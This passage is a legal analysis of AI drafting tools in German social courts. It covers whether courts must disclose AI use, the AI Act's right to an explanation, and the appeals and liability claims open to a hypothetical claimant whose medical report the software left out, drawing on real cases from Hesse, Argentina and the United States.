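Searches have found no German social court decision on whether judges must disclose AI use. The nearest case comes from Hesse's higher administrative court. VISAGUARD's *Administrative Court of Hesse reveals use of AI in writing judgments*, a law firm's blog post, reports that five web links in a decision of 24 June 2026 ended in a tag showing that they came from ChatGPT. The judges had researched Georgian law for a case about Ukrainians who fled to Georgia and then came to Germany. One link, given as evidence for a decree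 of February 2026, led to an article from 2025. Another was cited as a 2015 decree but opened a 2025 amendment.

The court answered that its findings were correct and supported by other sources. It said that judicial independence covers the use of AI but that judges must cross-check the results, which it said had been done. This reasonably describes how judges may do research, but judicial independence alone does not determine what the parties may know. The parties learned of the research from leftover characters in a web address, which someone copying it more carefully would have removed. The Corte Constitucional likewise observed that judges' use of AI had come to light only when they declared it, so there may be many more cases.

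### Before the ruling or after it

Germany's federal government regards AI in the courts as a supporting tool and legal assessments and decisions as a human responsibility. This position does not settle whether a court must disclose that it used AI, and no German rule expressly requires it to. Under the right to be heard, the court must disclose any new fact that the software introduces, but it probably does not have to disclose that the software worded a paragraph.

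There is a good practical reason to tell the parties before the ruling. Ms Keller has no legal training, but she knows that she spent five weeks in a clinic and that its doctors questioned her about work. If the court sends her the list of documents and asks whether anything important is missing or wrongly marked as a copy, she can object that the report was left out. After the ruling, she would have to appeal. She couldn't check for such errors if the court's letter told her only that it uses AI.

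The notice need not delay the case much. Before a Gerichtsbescheid, the court already has to write to the parties and let them comment. In an ordinary lawsuit, it could enclose the list with the summons to the hearing. In interim proceedings, which may leave only a few days, it could send the list with the authority's reply.

Opponents of disclosure can point out that courts have never disclosed a trainee's draft or a research assistant's memo. They also fear pointless objections and appeals. A party could use a chatbot to turn a one-line notice into a twenty-page objection about the dangers of AI. Only judges who were open about using AI would face these complaints.

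These objections are stronger against a general notice than against a list of documents. Suppose a court sends the list to 1,000 claimants and 150 reply. At ten minutes per reply, checking them takes 25 hours. If five replies each reveal a decisive document that the judge would have missed, the court has spent five hours per document, which is probably less time than an appeal would take. A pilot could easily replace these invented figures with real ones. A notice would not help anyone if the software only anonymised the judgment or corrected its spelling.

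### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

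The wording of Article 86 seems to include court rulings. Annex III lists tools that help judges apply the law, and the article exempts only systems for critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply. Losing a pension is a legal effect, and Ms Keller could plausibly argue that it harms her fundamental rights.

Three arguments could be made that she has no such right. The first is that the deployer is the court or the ministry, while the judge makes the decision. This is weak, because a judge decides on behalf of the court. The second is that the ruling may not be "on the basis of" the software's output if the judge settled the outcome before the software wrote. This is convincing for a draft written after the decision, unless the judge relied on a faulty overview beforehand. The third is that Article 86 allows exceptions under national law that comply with EU law, so Germany could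 rely on the secrecy of deliberation. This could justify withholding the instruction and the first draft, but hardly refusing to say that the court used a drafting assistant at all.

It is also debatable whether the right already applies or begins only with the postponed high-risk rules in December 2027, because Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those rules. If a ruling counted as an automated decision under the GDPR, that regulation would provide the right to an explanation instead.

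A useful answer to Ms Keller could briefly state that a drafting assistant worded the reasons on her working capacity after the judges had voted, that it had all four medical assessments, and that the judge checked and changed the text. This would not reveal how any judge voted. The written reasons already contain the main elements of the decision, so a court would add only the part about the software.

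The authority on the other side may have used AI too. Thomas Elsbury, a British tax adviser, suspected that the UK tax authority, HMRC, had done so because its letters rejecting claims for research tax relief resembled each other. He filed a freedom of information request in December 2023. HMRC at first confirmed that it held relevant information but withheld it, according to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025). It later refused to confirm or deny that it used AI, arguing that an answer could help fraudsters. A tribunal ruled that the public interest in transparency outweighed this concern, according to Tax Journal's *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*.

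A social court with a duty to investigate can ask a pension insurer or jobcentre whether it used software in refusing a claim, and put the answer in the file for both sides to read. The secrecy of judges' deliberations does not cover these authorities.

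## Who answers for a wrong ruling and how it can be corrected

Suppose the court in Ms Keller's case relied on the faulty overview that hid the clinic's full report. In March 2026 the court dismissed her lawsuit because it could not establish that her working capacity was already reduced by the deadline. The judgment mentions her stay in the clinic but not the doctors' finding on how many hours she could work. Ms Keller does not know that the court used AI.

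For most remedies, she does not need to know whether a program or a judge made the mistake, because an appeal court has to correct it either way. She has a right to inspect the file. If she or an adviser compares it with the judgment, she can prove that the finding is on page 656 and that the reasons do not address it. The cause matters only if she wants compensation or argues that no judge really decided her case.

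### From a correction to the Federal Social Court

Under the Social Courts Act, the *Sozialgerichtsgesetz (SGG)* (1953), most deadlines run from the day a party formally receives the written judgment.

| Remedy | Deadline | Use against the missing report |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an obvious error | None | None, because it is for slips such as "May 2052" |
| Correcting the statement of facts | Two weeks | Could add that the report exists, but would not change the result |
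| Deciding an overlooked claim | One month | Only if the court ruled on a full pension and forgot her request for at least half |
| Complaint that the court violated the right to be heard | Two weeks after learning of the violation, and at most a year after the ruling | None while another remedy is open |
| Appeal to the Higher Social Court | One month | A fresh review of the facts |
| Request for access to the Federal Social Court | One month, with reasons due after two | Very limited |

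The appeal is by far the most useful remedy, partly because the Higher Social Court must also consider new facts and evidence. Ms Keller can point out the missing report and ask the court to question the doctors who wrote it. She can also insist that the court hear a particular doctor as an expert, although it may make her pay the cost in advance.

A full review can still be brief. If the appeal judges unanimously consider the appeal unfounded and see no need for a hearing, they can dismiss it by written order after giving her a chance to comment. They cannot do this if the first decision was a Gerichtsbescheid. They can also refer to the first court's reasons instead of writing their own. An appeal that merely calls the judgment unfair could therefore end with the same incomplete reasons, but citing page 656 would make it much harder to dismiss.

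After that, her chances drop sharply. As the Landessozialgericht Niedersachsen-Bremen explains, a case reaches the Federal Social Court only if that court or the Higher Social Court admits it. They can admit it only for a question of fundamental importance, a departure from higher courts' case law, or a procedural error that may have affected the result. How the judges weighed the evidence does not count as such an error, and a failure to investigate counts only if the Higher Social Court refused a specific request for evidence without sufficient reason. Ms Keller would therefore have to request evidence from the clinic's doctors while her appeal is still pending. Few people without a lawyer know this, and the law does not require them to have one until they reach the Federal Social Court, when it is too late to make the request.

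Social law, however, is unusual in letting people claim a wrongly refused benefit even after a judgment has become final. Section 44 of the Social Code, Book X, requires the pension insurer to withdraw the wrongful refusal and pay up to four years of arrears. For basic income support, the limit is one year. Ms Keller can apply at any time and sue again if the insurer refuses, but she or the insurer must first discover the mistake.

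### Disputes too small for an appeal

An appeal needs permission if the dispute is about a benefit worth no more than 750 euros, unless it concerns recurring benefits for more than a year. Ms Keller's pension is well above this limit, but many benefit cuts are not. Even if a single adult loses the entire standard benefit for a month, the amount is below the limit.

Suppose the software leaves out a doctor's note that explains a missed appointment at the jobcentre. If the first court does not permit an appeal, the claimant has a month to ask the Higher Social Court for permission. A procedural error that may have affected the result is a sufficient reason to grant it, and overlooking the note would probably count as one. If the Higher Social Court refuses, the judgment becomes final.

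Parties have less protection against errors in interim orders. If an appeal in the main case would need permission, nobody can challenge the interim order before a higher court. The remaining remedy is a complaint that the court violated the right to be heard, and that complaint goes to the same court that made the mistake. German courts generally presume that judges have considered everything the parties submitted, even if the ruling does not mention it. The claimant therefore has to show that the judges did not, for example by pointing out that the order ignores her central argument. A court that introduces a drafting assistant for small urgent cases would therefore be using it where a higher court is least likely to catch an error.

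### Which defects count

A judgment that gives no reasons, or only phrases that would fit any case, has a serious defect. The judgment against Ms Keller does give reasons, but they are incomplete, so she would do better to complain that the court ignored evidence. An invented precedent is embarrassing for the court but may not help the losing party. If other reasons support the result, even the Federal Social Court has to let the judgment stand.

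The duty to investigate may become narrower. The Bundesregierung's bill *Entwurf eines Siebten Gesetzes zur Änderung der Verwaltungsgerichtsordnung und anderer Gesetze* (September 2026) would free administrative courts from inquiries that neither the parties' submissions nor other concrete signs suggest. It would also extend selected new rules to the social courts. If this rule were one of them, Ms Keller could still argue that a clinic's report in the file is a concrete sign. The judge, who had seen only the overview, might answer that there was no such sign. The court should not be able to rely on that answer, because its own software left the report out of the overview.

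The most serious objection is that the software decided the case and the judge only signed. This would violate the constitutional rule that judges decide, but Ms Keller could hardly prove it without the sealed record of instructions and drafts. In a robbery case in Esquel, Argentina, the proof was in the judgment itself, which still contained a chatbot's remark that the section was ready to copy and paste. In October 2025 the appeals chamber annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge. If the first judge had deleted that line, the defendant would probably not have discovered that AI had been used.

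### What can happen to the judge

A court president supervises judges' conduct but may not interfere with their decisions. The president could reprimand a judge for pasting medical records into a public chatbot, but not for giving the clinic's report too little weight. Signing drafts without reading them is probably a breach that the president may punish, because judicial independence protects a judge's decisions, and a judge who hasn't read the draft hasn't decided the case. It would be hard to prove from one missing report, though, because a judge who read the draft carefully but trusted the overview could have missed the same report.

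Perverting justice (Rechtsbeugung) is a crime punishable by one to five years in prison. It requires intent, and German courts convict only for a serious departure from the law. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice upheld the conviction of a judge who had approved restraints for people in care homes without the legally required hearings and had faked records of those hearings. Overlooking a report that the software did not show is not comparable. A judge who knowingly signed hundreds of drafts unread would come closer to the offence, but no German court appears to have decided such a case.

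Whether Ms Keller can get compensation also depends largely on whether the judge committed this crime. The state normally pays for its officials' mistakes, but under section 839(2) of the Civil Code, it is liable for a breach of duty in a judgment only if the breach is a crime, so even gross negligence is not enough. The rule probably covers most interim orders too. It does not cover wrongful refusal or delay, so the state may have to pay if a judge leaves an urgent application undecided for months, but not if the judge promptly signs a faulty draft.

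### Two withdrawn orders in the United States

In the summer of 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to the news site MeriTalk, his order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and cited declarations by four people who were not involved. In a shareholder lawsuit, an opinion by Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, attributed invented quotations to the defendants. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that both judges withdrew their rulings after the parties pointed out the errors.

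That October they explained the errors to Senator Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, and Neals blamed a law school intern's use of AI. Neither ruling had gone through the usual review in the judge's office, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025). But the judges themselves had signed both rulings, as The Washington Times (2025) pointed out.

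The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes the changes that Judges Wingate and Neals made. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, with printed copies of all cited cases attached. Neals has forbidden clerks and interns to use AI for drafting and has added several levels of review. The federal courts' administrative office had issued interim guidance in July 2025 that permits experiments with AI and suggests that users consider whether to disclose their use of it.

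Printed copies of the cases would expose an invented quotation, but they would not have revealed that the clinic's report was missing. The parties in the US cases could also see that names and quotations were wrong, whereas Ms Keller has to notice that something is missing, possibly without a lawyer.

Staff received much of the blame. A federal judge in Brazil also blamed an adviser's mistake after citing non-existent precedents in a 2023 ruling. If a court's official software writes the draft, there may be no clerk to blame, and the judge may instead blame the ministry that supplied the software. Searches have found no court in Europe that has withdrawn a ruling because of AI errors.

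### Claims against the ministry

Choosing software, testing it and installing updates are not judgments, so section 839(2) should not protect a ministry that does these things badly. If a pilot had shown that the tool hid important reports in one file out of fifty, and the ministry had introduced it without fixing the fault or warning the judges, Ms Keller would have a plausible claim. She would have to prove that officials negligently breached a duty meant to protect people like her, and that she would have won if the judge had seen the report. She would lose the claim if she had carelessly failed to appeal.

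The ministry could answer that the judge had a duty to read the file, so the software did not directly cause her loss. It could add that paying damages would bypass the rule that protects judgments. A court might well accept both arguments. The first is weaker if the ministry encouraged judges to rely on the tool, for instance by assuming that each case takes less time.

In 2026 the federal government was still examining whether liability for automated processing needs new rules, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*. The government wants a human to answer personally for every ruling, but this would not require the judge who overlooked the clinic's report to pay Ms Keller anything.

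### Claims against the vendor

The company that built the software has a contract with the ministry, not with Ms Keller. The contract can require the company to fix faults and reimburse the state for any damages. But the state seldom has to pay damages for a wrong judgment, so the reimbursement clause may be worth little. A promise to pay for finding and rechecking the affected files would be more useful.

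Germany's new product liability law initially looks more promising for claimants because people who suffer harm do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. The law implements a 2024 EU directive and replaces an act from 1989. In its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the Bundesregierung justifies the change partly by the importance of software as a product in its own right. Parliament passed the law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). It takes effect on 9 December 2026 and applies only to products that reach the market or enter service from that day, as McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* explains. The law would therefore not cover a tool already in use in March 2026.

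Even if the tool were newer, the vendor would probably not be liable for Ms Keller's pension. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property and, as Nicolas (2026) notes for the German law in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, loss of data. It does not cover purely financial losses such as an unpaid pension, and discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself. If the refusal demonstrably made her depression worse, she might have a claim for that harm, but she would have to show that the software caused it through the judge's decision. heise online's *Update for liability law* notes that the strict rules do not apply to open-source software developed and provided outside any business.

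### A loss nobody has to pay for

Suppose Ms Keller discovers the hidden report only in 2031. The pension insurer accepts that she should have received 900 euros a month since August 2024. Under section 44, it pays the arrears back to January 2027, and she loses the 29 months before that:

29 × 900 = 26,100 euros

The state is not liable for the judgment because the judge did not commit a crime. The ministry can blame the judge, and product liability does not cover the pension. Even if the claimant discovers the mistake early enough to receive all the arrears, she may have no claim for other losses, such as the cost of moving to a cheaper flat.

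Defenders of section 839(2) regard an appeal as the proper remedy. If everyone who lost a case could sue the state for damages, another court would have to decide the same dispute again, and no judgment would be final. Judges might also favour whichever party seemed more likely to sue. An appeal corrects the ruling itself, and Ms Keller pays no court fee for one in the social courts.

But an appeal helps only people who notice the error in time. A claim about the ministry's testing also need not threaten judicial independence, because nobody has to examine how the judge weighed the evidence. The argument about repeated litigation is harder to answer, since no court could award Ms Keller her lost pension without deciding whether she was entitled to it. It would be better to correct the pension decision first. The state could then compensate her for any remaining loss if the ministry knew of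 the fault or should have found it.

### When one fault affects many rulings

Judges make different mistakes, and most affect a single case. Shared software can repeat the same mistake in every file with a certain feature. Suppose several courts use one version of an assistant on 6,000 pension files. It hides an important medical report in 2 percent of them, and in a quarter of those the report would have changed the result:

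6,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 30 wrong rulings

If 100 judges decide these cases, most will have none of the 30. Appeal courts might correct five, treating each as an isolated oversight, and nobody would look for the other 25. Under the Social Courts Act, if more than 20 cases at one court concern the same official measure, the court can decide one or more test cases first and suspend the rest. This would work for a jobcentre's faulty rent limit, but not for a fault in the court's own software or for rulings that are already final.

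Britain's Post Office scandal shows how slowly individual appeals can correct a fault that affects many cases. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, many because an accounting system called Horizon showed false shortfalls. Years of appeals cleared only some of them, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

A recall procedure for court software would need an office that collects error reports from judges, appeal courts and claimants and can declare a fault. The Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte discuss risk management at federal, state and authority level, and such an office would fit within that system. The logs would have to identify every file the faulty version had processed. A corrected version could then reprocess these files and list the documents the old one had hidden. In the example, people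 would have to check 120 files at two hours each, which would take 240 hours, or about six weeks of one person's work. The courts would then write to the claimants, naming the hidden document and explaining what they can do.

Correcting the rulings is harder because neither a ministry nor a court president may change a judgment, and a final judgment binds both sides. Section 44 offers a way around this for benefits, but the authority that won the case makes the first decision. Parliament could give claimants the right to reopen the court case within, say, six months of the letter. It would also have to decide what happens if the fault helped the claimant. A recall should probably leave those rulings in place, because the claimants have relied on them and the authority had its own file and could have appealed.

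A court also cannot recall anything if it has deleted the records. For Ms Keller, it could keep only the case number, the software version and the page numbers of the hidden documents for several years after the ruling becomes final. That would be enough to find her case again without storing a second copy of her medical history.
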